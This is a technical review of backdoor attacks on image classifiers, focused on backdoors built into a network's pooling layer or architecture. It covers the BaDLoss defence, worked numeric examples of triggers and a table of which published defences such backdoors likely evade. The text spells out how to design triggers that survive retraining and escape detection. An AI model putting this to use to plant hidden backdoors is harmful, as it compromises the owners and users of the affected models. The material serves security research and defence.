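Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, a defence that examines individual training images instead of comparing classes. It records the network's error on each training image, and on 250 images known to be clean, over 30 passes through the data. It flags images whose errors change differently from those of the clean images. Suppose a typical clean image has errors of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 in three successive passes. A poisoned image that the network learns quickly might have errors of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.0, and one that it learns slowly might have 2.3, 2.2 and 1.9. Their distances from the clean image are about 1.3 and 1.7, so both stand out. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags only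 images learned quickly, so it would miss the second.

BaDLoss averages each image's distance to the 50 most similar clean examples, removes the 40% of images with the highest averages and trains a new network on the rest. When all the attacks were used together, it reduced their average success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on traffic signs. But if only 8% of the images are poisoned, at least four-fifths of the removed images are clean. When the attacks were tested one at a time, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. The researchers warn that the harm may be greatest for classes with few images, because the network's errors on them also tend to change in unusual ways during training.

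## Backdoors built into the pooling layer

The common tests covered only backdoors in the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put their backdoor in the last pooling layer, which has no weights. They assume the attacker can edit only the network's definition, the file that lists its operations and connections. The attacker cannot run other code on the owner's computer, set the weights after handing over the network, or decide which weights the owner trains.

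Such an attacker has an opportunity because people often copy network definitions from public code. Copies of well-known designs already differ from the originals in small, harmless ways, although TrojAI's testers argued that any departure from a published design would need an explanation. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The version in PyTorch's official collection does not quite match the published description, and users seldom check.

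### An extra path from the image

An ordinary pooling layer receives only the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. The altered layer also receives the image itself:

output = pool(F(x)) + g(x)

Here x is the image, F(x) stands for the feature maps, and g is a fixed function of the pixels that detects the trigger. The layer pools normally when the trigger is absent, because g is then close to zero. If the trigger is present, g adds large values to the pooled features, which then go to the classification layers.

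Suppose a network has two pooled features and three classes. The weights are 1.0 and −0.5 for "cat", −0.4 and 1.2 for "dog", and 0.6 and 0.6 for "truck". The trigger adds 50 to both features.

| Image | Pooled features | Scores for cat, dog, truck | Scores with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 and 1 | 3.5, −0.4, 3.0 | 28.5, 39.6, 63.0 |
| Dog | 1 and 4 | −1.0, 4.4, 3.0 | 24.0, 44.4, 63.0 |

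The network now classifies both images as trucks. The trigger raises each class's score by 50 times the sum of its weights, and these sums are 0.5 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 1.2 for "truck". These increases are so large that the image's content hardly matters. "Truck" scores highest only because of how training happened to set the weights, and another round of training could put "dog" first instead. The attacker can expect most answers to be wrong but doesn't know which class the network will output.

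### What the detector needs to survive retraining

The function g has to work directly on the image because the activations inside the network have no fixed meaning. A channel that responds to black-and-white edges in one trained network may respond to blue sky in another. The order of the filters changes even when the owner retrains on the same data. An attacker who does not know the future weights therefore cannot design a detector for these activations. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that backdoors consistently failed when the detector did not operate directly on the image.

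Langford and colleagues state this condition more generally. The detector needs some version of the image that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. Besides the raw pixels, this could be the network's final class scores or the output of layers that the owner keeps frozen. If someone adapts a downloaded network by retraining only its classification layers, the pooled features keep their meaning, so a detector could use them instead of the image.

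The detector must also consist of fixed operations, because retraining would overwrite any trained weights it had. Without trained weights, its gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so training cannot change it.

Training can still change the layers that receive the detector's output. In the example above, the trigger works because the three sums of weights differ. If they were all 0.8, the trigger would raise every score by 40 and the answer would stay the same. As long as g is zero on every training image, it doesn't cause training to make the sums equal. But if g is also nonzero on some ordinary training images, the network misclassifies them, and training adjusts the weights to correct these mistakes. With enough such images, the network learns to cancel g. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw some of their designs fail this way. They mention that a network can also cancel the backdoor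 by learning a second function equal to it and subtracting that function.

A detector that seldom fires by mistake therefore helps the attacker by preserving clean accuracy and giving training nothing to correct. The researchers' first version reacted to a small white square, but many ordinary pictures contain white areas. Their second version reacted only where black and white pixels occurred close together, as in a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. When they trained both versions honestly on CIFAR-10, the second had higher clean accuracy, and the trigger reduced its accuracy to chance.

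They also tried to find backdoored architectures automatically by changing the goal of a program that searches for good network designs. The search found designs that performed slightly worse on images with the trigger, but the effect was too small to change many predictions and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning. The only backdoors from this search that survived responded to impossible images, such as ones with negative pixel values. The researchers blame the limited range of designs the program could consider for these weak results. Childress and colleagues describe later work in which a manipulated search did select designs with a dormant shortcut.

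### Results before and after retraining

In their main experiments, Bober-Irizar and colleagues used VGG-11, a network with eleven trained layers, to compare the altered pooling layer with two weight backdoors. One came from poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, and the other from editing a trained network's weights by hand. Because the pooling-layer backdoor is untargeted, they measured triggered accuracy, the share of images with the trigger that the network still classifies correctly. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 before any retraining by the owner.

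| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Altered pooling layer | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The last row corresponds to an attack success rate of 90%, the measure used for other backdoors. This is the highest rate possible on CIFAR-10 for a backdoor that sends every image to the same class, because a tenth of the images already belong to that class. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 networks and reported the one in which the trigger reduced accuracy by the largest factor, among those with clean accuracy of at least 75%. An attacker who supplies a trained network could select the best one in the same way, but an attacker who supplies only the network's definition cannot.

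In the second experiment, the attacker supplied a network trained on German traffic signs, and the owner fine-tuned it on Belgian ones, for which there are far fewer images. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data, and the poisoned-data backdoor faded over the following passes. The pooling-layer backdoor kept working throughout the 20 passes. Its triggered accuracy jumped from time to time because the class it sent images to changed with the weights, which fits the truck example.

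In the third experiment, the owner replaces the weights with random ones and retrains the network on different data. The networks were first trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained to recognise twelve celebrities. As expected, this removed both weight backdoors, and the trigger affected the networks that had carried them no more than it affected networks that never had a backdoor. In the networks with the altered pooling layer, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

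Bober-Irizar and colleagues illustrate this with four faces. Without the trigger, the retrained network named all four correctly, but it was only 37% confident about one of them, compared with 91% for a network without a backdoor. With the trigger, it identified all four as Will Smith with 100% confidence. The attacker had not chosen him and had no influence on the weights that produced this result. A backdoor that its designers call untargeted can therefore have a consistent target class after training, though the class may differ between training runs.

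The researchers repeated the retraining on the faces, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with 50 networks for each attack and dataset. The altered pooling layer remained effective on all three, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. These results are stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 table because they describe the whole range of networks, not just the best one, but they still come from small images and one design.

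*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* applies the same idea to the average pooling layer of ResNet-18, but adds the extra path to a network that has already been trained. Its trigger changes each colour value by at most one step out of 255 instead of adding a visible patch. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% on clean images and 41% when images from five of the ten classes carried the trigger. If every image with the trigger were misclassified, accuracy should fall by half, to 40.5%, so the trigger must have worked almost every time.

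### Choosing the target class

The attacker cannot choose the target class through the pooling layer alone, because the architecture treats all classes alike. In a standard classifier, every class score is a weighted sum of the same features, so swapping two classes before training would give an equally good network. Later training determines which class's score the attacker's addition to the pooled features raises.

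To target one class, the attacker has to break this symmetry. Bober-Irizar and colleagues did so by routing the detector's signal around the classification layers and adding it to a single class score. On CIFAR-10, after retraining from scratch, this version sent 100% of images with the trigger to the chosen class, whichever class they picked. But it requires an unusual output layer, which is much easier to notice, so they concentrated on the untargeted version. The targeted version also doesn't act through the pooled features, so a defender who examines only those would see nothing unusual.

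The attacker also chooses a class by its position in the list, whatever that class represents. If the owner retrains the network for another task, the third class might be a stop sign or a cat, so the attacker needs to know or guess the order of the owner's labels for the choice to be useful.

### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

Langford and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 design, say that it detects only a checkerboard, works only some of the time, and can be disabled by training. Its detector also gives small positive values on ordinary images. A network trained with the altered layer learns to compensate for these values, but adding the layer to a network that has already been trained lowers its accuracy.

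They replaced this detector with one built from logic gates, which are fixed operations with yes-or-no outputs. It can respond to any pattern the attacker chooses, and it outputs exactly zero if the pattern is absent. To check that the backdoor does not affect training, they trained networks with and without it from the same random starting point. The final weights were identical to the last bit, so a method that examines only the weights must give the same result for both networks.

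They also describe a version that no training can remove. If f(x) is the network's normal output and d(x) is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, the altered output is

f(x) × (1 − d(x))

When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever the weights are. The gradient is also zero, so the network learns nothing from images that contain the trigger. If the backdoor instead added g to the pooled features, a defender who had found the trigger could in principle train the network to cancel it. However, if the outputs are scores for ten classes, softmax turns the zeros into a probability of exactly 10% for every class, which a defender might notice.

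Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by three choices. The detector can use only operations, or it can also use constants stored in the computational graph. The attack can be targeted or untargeted. And the signal can travel from the detector to the place where it takes effect in three ways:

- On a separate path, it bypasses the network's ordinary calculations and joins them later. The pooling-layer backdoor of 2022 belongs here.
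- On a shared path, it passes through the network's ordinary layers, mixed with the data about the image.
- On an interleaved path, it repeatedly leaves the ordinary layers and rejoins them. This requires several partial detectors, and no single one of them is the whole backdoor.

Combining two kinds of detector, three paths and two goals gives twelve types of backdoor. Langford and colleagues built all of them for ResNet-18 and trained them on CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger. Every type had an attack success rate of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy. The types differed in how much they slowed the network and how much code they added, and a defender could measure both.

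| Path and goal | Increase in running time | Added lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, either goal | 4.3% to 6.0% | 6 to 9 |
| Interleaved, either goal | 6.2% to 8.0% | 15 to 22 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% to 4.4% | 6 to 8 |
| Shared, targeted | 4.5% or 11,380% | More than 100 |

The targeted backdoor on a shared path needs so much code because it cannot overwrite the answer and must instead change the data so that the remaining layers classify it as the target class. With a detector that uses only operations, this made the network more than a hundred times slower, which any owner would notice. A 5% increase in running time is harder to spot without a clean copy of the network for comparison.

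The backdoor causes no loss in accuracy if its detector is perfect. Langford and colleagues also added imperfect detectors to a trained ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 92.96%. An average false signal of 0.01 made no noticeable difference. At 0.1, accuracy fell to 90.76% for a targeted backdoor on a shared path but did not fall for the two other types they tested. Even a fairly poor detector may therefore reduce accuracy too little to make the owner suspicious.

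Some stronger claims about this work are hard to trace. The survey by Childress and colleagues attributes the 96.2% success rate after retraining, mentioned earlier, to an ImageNet experiment by Langford and colleagues, but the 2024 version of the Langford paper contains no such experiment. The survey also presents its list of twelve backdoor types as an adaptation of the Langford list, but it sorts them mainly by where the attacker intervenes, such as in the design or in the software that prepares a network for use.

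Later work describes attacks that do more than cause wrong labels. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that an altered architecture can let an attacker steal or change the data of other users whose requests are in the same batch.

### Ordinary pooling and poisoned data

An unaltered pooling layer can also affect a backdoor. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) studied networks that average each channel's activations into a single number, which discards their positions. Such a network might therefore respond to a trigger anywhere in an image, even if the trigger was in the same place in every poisoned training image.

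To test this, Koffas and colleagues trained pairs of networks that were alike except that one used global average pooling, and moved the trigger between training and testing. The results depended heavily on the network. In a large sound classifier with global average pooling, a short tone worked equally well as a trigger at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. Without the pooling, the tone had to be in the same place as in training. In a small sound classifier with 30 classes, the pooling prevented the attack even when the tone did not move. They suggest that this network had too little capacity to learn the trigger from a few poisoned recordings.

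The effect was weak on images. They poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 training images with a square patch and tested the patch in two corners and the centre. The attack success rate reached 90% only when the patch was in the same position as in training. In other positions, global average pooling raised the rate to about 33% at best, and adding much more poison hardly increased it. They conclude that a trigger that works anywhere because of this layer is "a very rare event".

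The backdoor in these experiments is a weight backdoor, and the pooling layer follows its published design. A defender therefore has no reason to be suspicious on finding global average pooling in a network, though an extra connection from the image to that layer would be suspicious.

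## Which defences a backdoored pooling layer would evade

A defence can find a backdoor only through the traces it leaves. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that defences for finished networks, from trigger inversion to pruning, all rely on structural traces of the attack. A backdoored pooling layer leaves fewer traces than a weight backdoor. The training set contains no poisoned images, and the weights do not hold the backdoor. The extra branch from the image to the pooling layer adds zero or close to it unless the image contains the trigger.

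Unless stated otherwise, the backdoor in this section is Bober-Irizar and colleagues' untargeted one, triggered by a small black-and-white checkerboard. They found in experiments that it survives fine-tuning and retraining. Most of the other conclusions here are inferences from how each defence and the branch work.

Langford and colleagues found that a perfect branch leaves the trained weights identical to those of a network without the backdoor. On images without the trigger, the two networks also produce the same activations, class scores and gradients for every weight. A method that uses only weights and clean images must therefore produce the same result for both. To tell them apart, a defence has to search beyond the clean images or examine an image that contains the trigger.

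### A worked example

Suppose a pooled feature has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on clean images, and the branch adds 40 when the trigger is present.

| Where the defender measures | Typical clean image | Same image with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output of the branch | 0 | 40 |
| After the addition | 1.0 | 41.0 |
| After clipping at 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

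The addition moves the feature by 133 standard deviations. A monitor placed after the addition could detect this with a threshold of five standard deviations, or 2.5, and would hardly ever stop a clean image. A monitor on the last convolutional layer would record nothing unusual unless the trained filters happened to respond to the checkerboard. With a weight backdoor, the trigger's signal has to pass through the convolutional layers, so the monitor's position matters less.

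A plot by Bober-Irizar and colleagues supports the idea that the trigger produces a gross outlier in the activations. For a picture of a frog with the trigger, their branch produced a large value in one corner of the activation map and nowhere else.

Clipping at 1.9, three deviations above the mean, limits the rise to 0.9. This preserves the prediction only if the branch affects few enough features. Suppose a picture's score for "cat" is 4 higher than its score for "truck", and each affected feature favours "truck" over "cat" by 0.3 per unit. With ten affected features, the trigger shifts the balance towards "truck" by 120 without clipping but only 2.7 with it, so the clipped model still answers "cat". With 20 affected features, the shift with clipping is 5.4, and the answer becomes "truck".

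If the branch adds 40 to every pooled feature, clipping removes the outliers by setting each feature to its upper bound. The classification layers then receive the same numbers for every image with the trigger, so they return the same class whatever the image shows.

How much the branch can overwrite therefore depends on the network's design. AlexNet, the early convolutional network that Bober-Irizar and colleagues used to explain their backdoor, keeps a six-by-six grid for each channel after pooling. A small trigger should affect only one or a few of the 36 positions, leaving most of the image's content intact. ResNet-18 keeps only one number per channel, so the branch can overwrite all of that content.

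Clipping would also depend on where the defender applies it, since bounds on layers before the altered pooling layer would not limit the branch's output. Bounding the altered layer's own output would work as in the example, but Wang and colleagues tested clipping on weight backdoors.

### Filters for poisoned training images

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all assume that some training images contain the trigger. An attacker who changes only the network's definition adds no such images, so there are none for these filters to find. At worst, the filters flag clean images and the defender discards them.

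Childress and colleagues reach the same conclusion about clustering and spectral signatures, because the branch can stay dormant on clean data. They argue this without testing it, but there is little reason to doubt it if the branch never responds to a clean image.

An imperfect branch could give itself away. The first version by Bober-Irizar and colleagues sometimes responded to ordinary white areas. Suppose one of the 5,000 training images in a class sets off the branch by accident and raises the pooled feature by 40. The formula from Spectral Signatures gives an increase in variance of

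(1/5,000) × (4,999/5,000) × 40² ≈ 0.32

The clean variance is only 0.3² = 0.09, so a single image would dominate this direction and get by far the highest score. Removing the image would not remove the backdoor, but a defender who looked at it first would see a correctly labelled picture with a very large activation, and perhaps a pattern resembling the trigger.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning looks for channels that are inactive on clean data. The branch is also inactive on clean data, but it is not among the channels that Fine-Pruning ranks, which are those of the last convolutional layer.

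If the defender prunes the channel that supplies the pooled feature in the example, the feature's value before the addition falls from 1.0 to 0. The trigger still raises it to 40, because pruning removes an ordinary feature and does not change the size of the addition.

Choosing which channels to prune in a different way would not help. Channel Lipschitz Pruning uses only the weights, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning uses the weights and clean images. With a perfect branch, both would prune the same channels as in a network without the backdoor. The stored batch normalisation statistics would also match those of clean images, since no image in the training set contained the trigger.

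Fine-tuning fails too, because the branch has no weights to change and normally causes no errors for training to correct. The measurements on fine-tuning and complete retraining confirm this. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also write that the backdoor survives fine-pruning, but they give no figures.

*ShadowLogic* (2025), which concerns language models, cites earlier work in which backdoors in the computational graph survived fine-tuning or pruning. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), Pang, Li and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to an architecture that an automated search had selected for its vulnerability, and the attack kept most of its success on CIFAR-10. That architecture has no separate branch with a fixed detector, so the result is only indirect evidence about the pooling layer.

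The survey by Childress and colleagues is inconsistent about whether pruning works against architectural backdoors. It says in one place that pruning can disable simple backdoors with a single path, citing the 2018 Fine-Pruning paper, which tested weight backdoors. Elsewhere it calls pruning poorly suited to architectural backdoors. The second statement fits better with how architectural backdoors work.

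### Margins and weights of the target class

MM-BD relies on the network overfitting to a trigger that is repeated many times in training, but the trigger for a backdoored pooling layer never appears in training. The attacker also hasn't chosen a target class, so it seems that no test that looks for one would work.

But an untargeted backdoor can still favour one class. The retrained face network, for example, classified all four pictures containing the trigger as the same celebrity.

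In the two-feature example from the previous section, adding 50 to both features raised the scores by 25 for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 60 for "truck". The trigger therefore increases the margin of "truck" over "dog" by 20. It reduces the margins for "cat" and "dog", so a search for their largest margins would avoid it. If the search for "truck" found the trigger, "truck" would be the only class with an abnormal margin. MM-BD would then correctly raise an alarm, though for a different reason from the one Wang and colleagues had in mind.

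MM-BD starts its search from random pixels, so some nearly black pixels are next to nearly white ones. This might be a good starting point for finding a checkerboard, if the branch has useful gradients.

Some networks keep a grid after pooling, so their classification layers have separate weights for each position. Checkerboards in different parts of the image might then favour different classes. Several classes could reach large margins, so no single class would be an outlier.

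DFBScanner, which examines only the final layer, would do worse than MM-BD. "Truck" gets the highest score in the example because its weights have the largest sum, but ordinary training produced those weights, and a network without a backdoor could have the same ones. The scanner might correctly rank "truck" first but find no sign of a backdoor.

ABS has a similar problem if it stimulates the pooled features directly. Raising both features by 50 also makes a clean network with these weights output "truck", so the result would not distinguish a clean network from a backdoored one.

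Detectors such as MNTD, which are trained on example networks, compare networks' outputs on a fixed set of query images. If no query triggers the branch, the outputs match those of a clean network. *ArcGen* adds layers that compensate for differences between architectures, but these layers would not help. If the branch did change the outputs slightly, they might remove the change along with the architectural differences.

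### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse relies on there being a class that a small change can reach from almost any image. The checkerboard meets this condition if it sends most images to the same class. The search also needs a gradient that leads towards the trigger, and whether one exists depends on how the branch detects the trigger.

The contrast of the checkerboard, s, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (pure black and white). The table compares two invented detectors. The smooth one outputs 40s⁶, while the other jumps from 0 to 40 at a contrast of 0.95. The slope is the change in output per unit of contrast, which determines the gradient that the search receives.

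| Contrast | Smooth detector: output | Smooth detector: slope | Step detector: output | Step detector: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 21.3 | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 240 | 40 | 0 |

The smooth detector's slope is tiny at first but grows quickly, so a search that starts with a faint checkerboard could follow it to the full trigger. The step detector gives the search no slope to follow at any contrast. The 2022 design is smooth, so Neural Cleanse and MM-BD might detect it. Langford and colleagues built their logic gates from a step-like function, which should defeat both methods even if the trigger is small and always leads to the same class.

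A defender could also try candidate triggers without following a gradient. A three-by-three patch of black and white pixels has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns and 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. That gives 460,800 candidates, which is manageable for a small network, but a five-by-five patch has about 26 billion. DeBackdoor, which Childress and colleagues consider promising for architectural backdoors, instead scores its guesses and improves the better ones. With a step detector, however, the branch would give every guess short of the trigger the same score.

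*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* reports that Neural Cleanse failed against a backdoor branch at the pooling layer. That branch rounds the pixel values, which removes the gradient. Its trigger also covers the whole image, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes spread-out triggers as much harder to find than patches. The missing gradient, the spread-out trigger or both could have caused the failure, so it is little evidence of how Neural Cleanse would do against a smooth detector with a visible checkerboard trigger.

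FeatureRE looks for consistent activations in the last convolutional layer. The branch bypasses this layer, so FeatureRE would probably miss the backdoor even if the gradients were useful.

### Blending, brightening and scaling

STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the defender blends the image with another one. This is plausible for a trained network, which has learned to recognise the trigger on many backgrounds. A fixed detector may fail far more easily. If each image contributes half of the blend, the contrast of the checkerboard falls by about half, and pixels from the other image disturb the pattern.

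In the table, halving the contrast reduces the smooth detector's output from 40 to 0.6, or two standard deviations of the pooled feature, and the step detector's output to zero. The network would then be about as uncertain about the blend as about a blend of clean images, so STRIP would not flag the image. If the branch survived blending, the network would keep returning the same class with high confidence, which STRIP would detect. STRIP failed in a small test with the pixel-rounding branch, whose trigger changes each colour value by at most one step. The checkerboard is easier to preserve, so STRIP might detect it, but evasion seems more likely.

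Brightening the image could have the opposite result, because SCALE-UP leaves pure black and white pixels unchanged, and so the checkerboard survives. The branch should keep responding, so all five brightened copies should keep their label. SCALE-UP would probably flag the image, though it also flags many clean ones. It failed on the one-step trigger, but multiplying the pixel values should destroy that kind of pattern.

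IBD-PSC scales the late batch normalisation layers instead of the pixels. The branch bypasses these layers, so its addition stays at 40 while the ordinary features grow. If scaling five layers by 1.5 multiplies the features by about 1.5⁵ = 7.6, a feature of 1.0 rises to 7.6 and the branch still dominates, so the image would keep its label and IBD-PSC would flag it. With ten scaled layers, the same feature would rise to about 58, which exceeds 40 and might change the label. The outcome could therefore depend on how many layers IBD-PSC scales, and the method has no published test on this design.

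### Removing the patch

The branch responds to pixels, so covering the checkerboard should return its output to zero. The rest of the network has no backdoor and can then classify what remains of the image. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore expect that Februus and SentiNet would probably defeat their attack, but they add that an attacker could instead choose a trigger that covers the whole image.

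Their prediction assumes that the defence can locate the patch. Both methods use Grad-CAM, and Februus calculates its map from the last convolutional layer. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of pooled features, each consisting of a channel's average plus the branch's output g:

y = Σₖ wₖ (average of Aₖ + g)

Grad-CAM multiplies the activations in Aₖ by their effect on y. Neither includes g. The map for "truck" would therefore show whatever parts of the cat picture slightly resemble a truck, and it would highlight the checkerboard only if the trained filters also responded to it. Childress and colleagues expect the map to concentrate on the trigger in a backdoored network, but it need not when the signal bypasses the layer the map describes.

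In networks where the final pooling layer keeps a grid, SentiNet is more likely to detect the backdoor because it uses that layer's output. If the output includes the addition, the map has a very large value near the trigger, and SentiNet's pasting and noise tests should then identify the region as a trigger.

TRIM queries the model to find which regions act as triggers instead of using Grad-CAM, so it should find a small patch wherever the signal enters the network. A trigger spread over the whole image would defeat all three methods, because removing one region would not remove it.

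### Comparing the features with the answer

The monitor before the addition failed because the values it recorded were normal. However, they were typical of a cat, while the network predicted "truck". A defence that compares these values with the predicted class may therefore succeed even without access to the pooled features.

Beatrix makes such a comparison. A cat picture with the trigger produces the same combinations of activations as other cat pictures in every convolutional layer, and Beatrix would compare them with those of truck pictures.

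TED would detect a similar contradiction. Suppose the nearest clean truck image ranks 60th, 55th, 48th and 45th in four successive convolutional layers. For a real truck, it would usually rank near 1st by the last layer. A weight backdoor may make the later ranks look more normal by gradually moving the image towards the target class. This branch changes nothing until the pooling layer, so the contradiction should be unusually clear.

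Neither method has a published result for this backdoor. Both may also flag ordinary mistakes, because a clean cat picture that the network misclassifies as a truck can have cat-like features too.

### Small values, zeros and later connections

Monitoring the pooled features could miss a backdoor if the attacker designed the branch to keep each feature within its normal range. Suppose the branch adds 0.6, or two standard deviations, to each of 200 pooled features. No single feature would look abnormal, and clipping at 1.9 would leave a typical shifted value of 1.6 unchanged.

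The shift is easier to detect when the 200 features are considered together. If they vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.021, so a shift of 0.6 is 28 standard deviations. Real features tend to vary together, but even with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the shift is about six standard deviations. A monitor that considers the features jointly could therefore detect a change that separate thresholds on each feature miss.

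Small additions also make the attack less reliable. An attacker who doesn't know the future weights cannot choose which features to raise. Suppose the picture's score for "cat" is again 4 higher than its score for "truck", and the 200 weights for "truck" exceed those for "cat" by a total of 10. The trigger then shifts the balance by 6 and changes the answer to "truck". If another round of training reduces that total to 5, the trigger shifts the balance by only 3 and the attack fails. Larger additions make the attack depend less on the weights. An attacker who supplies a trained network that the owner uses unchanged can more easily keep the additions small.

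The branch could also force the pooled features to zero, which in the example is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. Clipping would fail completely because it only imposes an upper bound. A monitor that also checks for low values would easily detect this, because hundreds of features would fall to zero at once. It would be harder to detect in networks where many pooled features are zero on ordinary images.

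If the branch joins after the monitored layer, the pooled features contain no sign of it. The targeted version by Bober-Irizar and colleagues adds its signal to one class score, and one design by Langford and colleagues forces all the class scores to zero. Langford and colleagues also built a backdoor that uses only the network's output and responds when an image has features of several particular classes. Its trigger doesn't have to be a small patch, so removing a region of the image might not stop it either.

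Thresholds cannot cover all these cases, but a defender could recompute a layer's output and compare it with what the network produced. If the pooled features and the final layer's weights give "truck" a score of 3 and the network returns 43, something has added 40. The same comparison at the pooling layer would reveal small additions and forced zeros, as long as the changes exceed rounding error. This method works only when an image with the trigger arrives, and the defender must know what each layer is supposed to calculate.

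### Verdict for each signal

The verdicts below apply to the 2022 checkerboard design with large additions. Only the verdict marked "measured" comes from experiments on that design. The others are inferences, and those marked "untested" are cases where the reasoning could support either verdict.

| Signal | Access needed | Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters or outliers among training activations | Training set and network | Some training images contain the trigger | Evades |
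| Silent, sensitive or amplifying channels | Weights, usually with clean images | Trained channels carry the backdoor | Evades |
| Loss of the backdoor after fine-tuning or retraining | Weights and training images | The weights hold the backdoor | Evades (measured) |
| Unusual final-layer weights | Weights and example networks | Training on the trigger changed the target's weights | Evades |
| Answers to query images | Class probabilities and example networks | The backdoor changes some of the answers | Likely evades |
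| Abnormally large margin | Network | One class stands out and the search can reach its margin | Untested |
| Small reconstructed trigger | Network and clean images | One class is easy to reach and gradients lead to the trigger | Untested; likely evades with a step detector |
| Stable prediction after blending | Class probabilities and clean images | The trigger survives blending | Likely evades |
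| Stable label after brightening | Predicted labels | The trigger survives brightening | Likely caught |
| Stable prediction after scaling the network | Parameters and clean images | The trigger outweighs the scaled features | Untested |
| Small region that decides the answer | Feature maps, or repeated queries | The defence can locate and remove the patch | Likely caught, but Februus may miss the patch |
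| Features that do not fit the predicted class | Activations and clean images | The convolutional features still match the true class | Likely caught |
| Outlying values before the addition | Last convolutional layer and clean images | The trigger's signal passes through this layer | Likely evades |
| Outlying values after the addition | Pooled features and clean images | The branch adds values outside the normal range | Likely caught |
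| Prediction restored by clipping pooled features | Control of the pooling layer's output and clean images | Enough of the image's content remains after clipping | Untested |

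## Published tests and proofs about evasion

Most of the verdicts above rest on reasoning rather than experiments. The closest published experiment is in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, which Ma, Wei and colleagues released in December 2024 and revised in 2025. They added a branch from the image to the output of the average pooling layer in a trained ResNet-18, and found that none of STRIP, SCALE-UP, Grad-CAM and Neural Cleanse revealed the backdoor.

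### Four tests of a pooling-layer backdoor

The one-step trigger described earlier is a pattern in the exact values of nearly all the pixels, so it has no location or visible shape, unlike a checkerboard. Ordinary networks seem unable to learn it. When Ma and colleagues used the same trigger to poison the training data of a network without the branch, the attack success rate fell as training continued.

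With the branch, the trigger worked on all three datasets tested. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 94% to 43% when images of five of the ten digits carried the trigger. On German traffic signs, it fell from 94% to 26% when images of five classes carried the trigger. The 26% is puzzling because the five largest of the 43 classes hold less than a third of the standard test images. The experiment may have used only some of the classes.

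| Check | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger | Similar entropies, no alarms |
| SCALE-UP | 20 images from one class, with and without the trigger | Similar scores |
| Grad-CAM | Example images from three datasets | Similar maps in all four layers examined |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructed triggers for different classes | Anomaly index never above 2 |

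These samples are small, so a detector that misses all 20 images could still have a true detection rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also didn't run the four checks on a network with an ordinary weight backdoor, which would have shown whether the checks were set up correctly.

STRIP and SCALE-UP change the pixel values, which should destroy this trigger, so their failure to detect the backdoor is weak evidence that they would miss one triggered by a checkerboard. The Grad-CAM result is also unsurprising, since the branch bypasses the layers that the maps describe.

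The Neural Cleanse result is harder to interpret because the attack is untargeted. The paper reports how far accuracy fell but not which wrong classes the network predicted. If the predictions varied, there was no single target class to find. If they all fell in one class, Neural Cleanse missed a consistent target, perhaps because the branch provided no useful gradient.

Ma and colleagues did not test clustering, pruning or a monitor on the pooled features. The monitor is the most important omission because their branch adds a large value to those features.

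The trigger is also fragile. According to the paper, standardising the pixel values, which is routine before an image enters a network, can stop the backdoor from working. A modified version still worked after standardisation on CIFAR-10 but did not work on simpler datasets such as the house numbers. Adding random noise of one step in pixel value to each pixel would probably stop the original version too, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the paper doesn't test this.

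Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a larger test since.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues predicted that fine-pruning would not stop their checkerboard backdoor but that Februus and SentiNet probably would. The experiment doesn't test these predictions either, but it does support their warning that an architectural backdoor need not use a patch.

### A backdoor that appears after compilation

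A test's result can also depend on which version of the network the defender examines. Before a network runs on a phone or server, a compiler often translates it into faster code for that device. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built networks whose backdoor has no effect until an official, unmodified compiler translates them.

This is possible because compilers reorder calculations and computers round the results. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would round back down. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. In ordinary networks, compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth and did not change any predicted label in a sample of 100 images.

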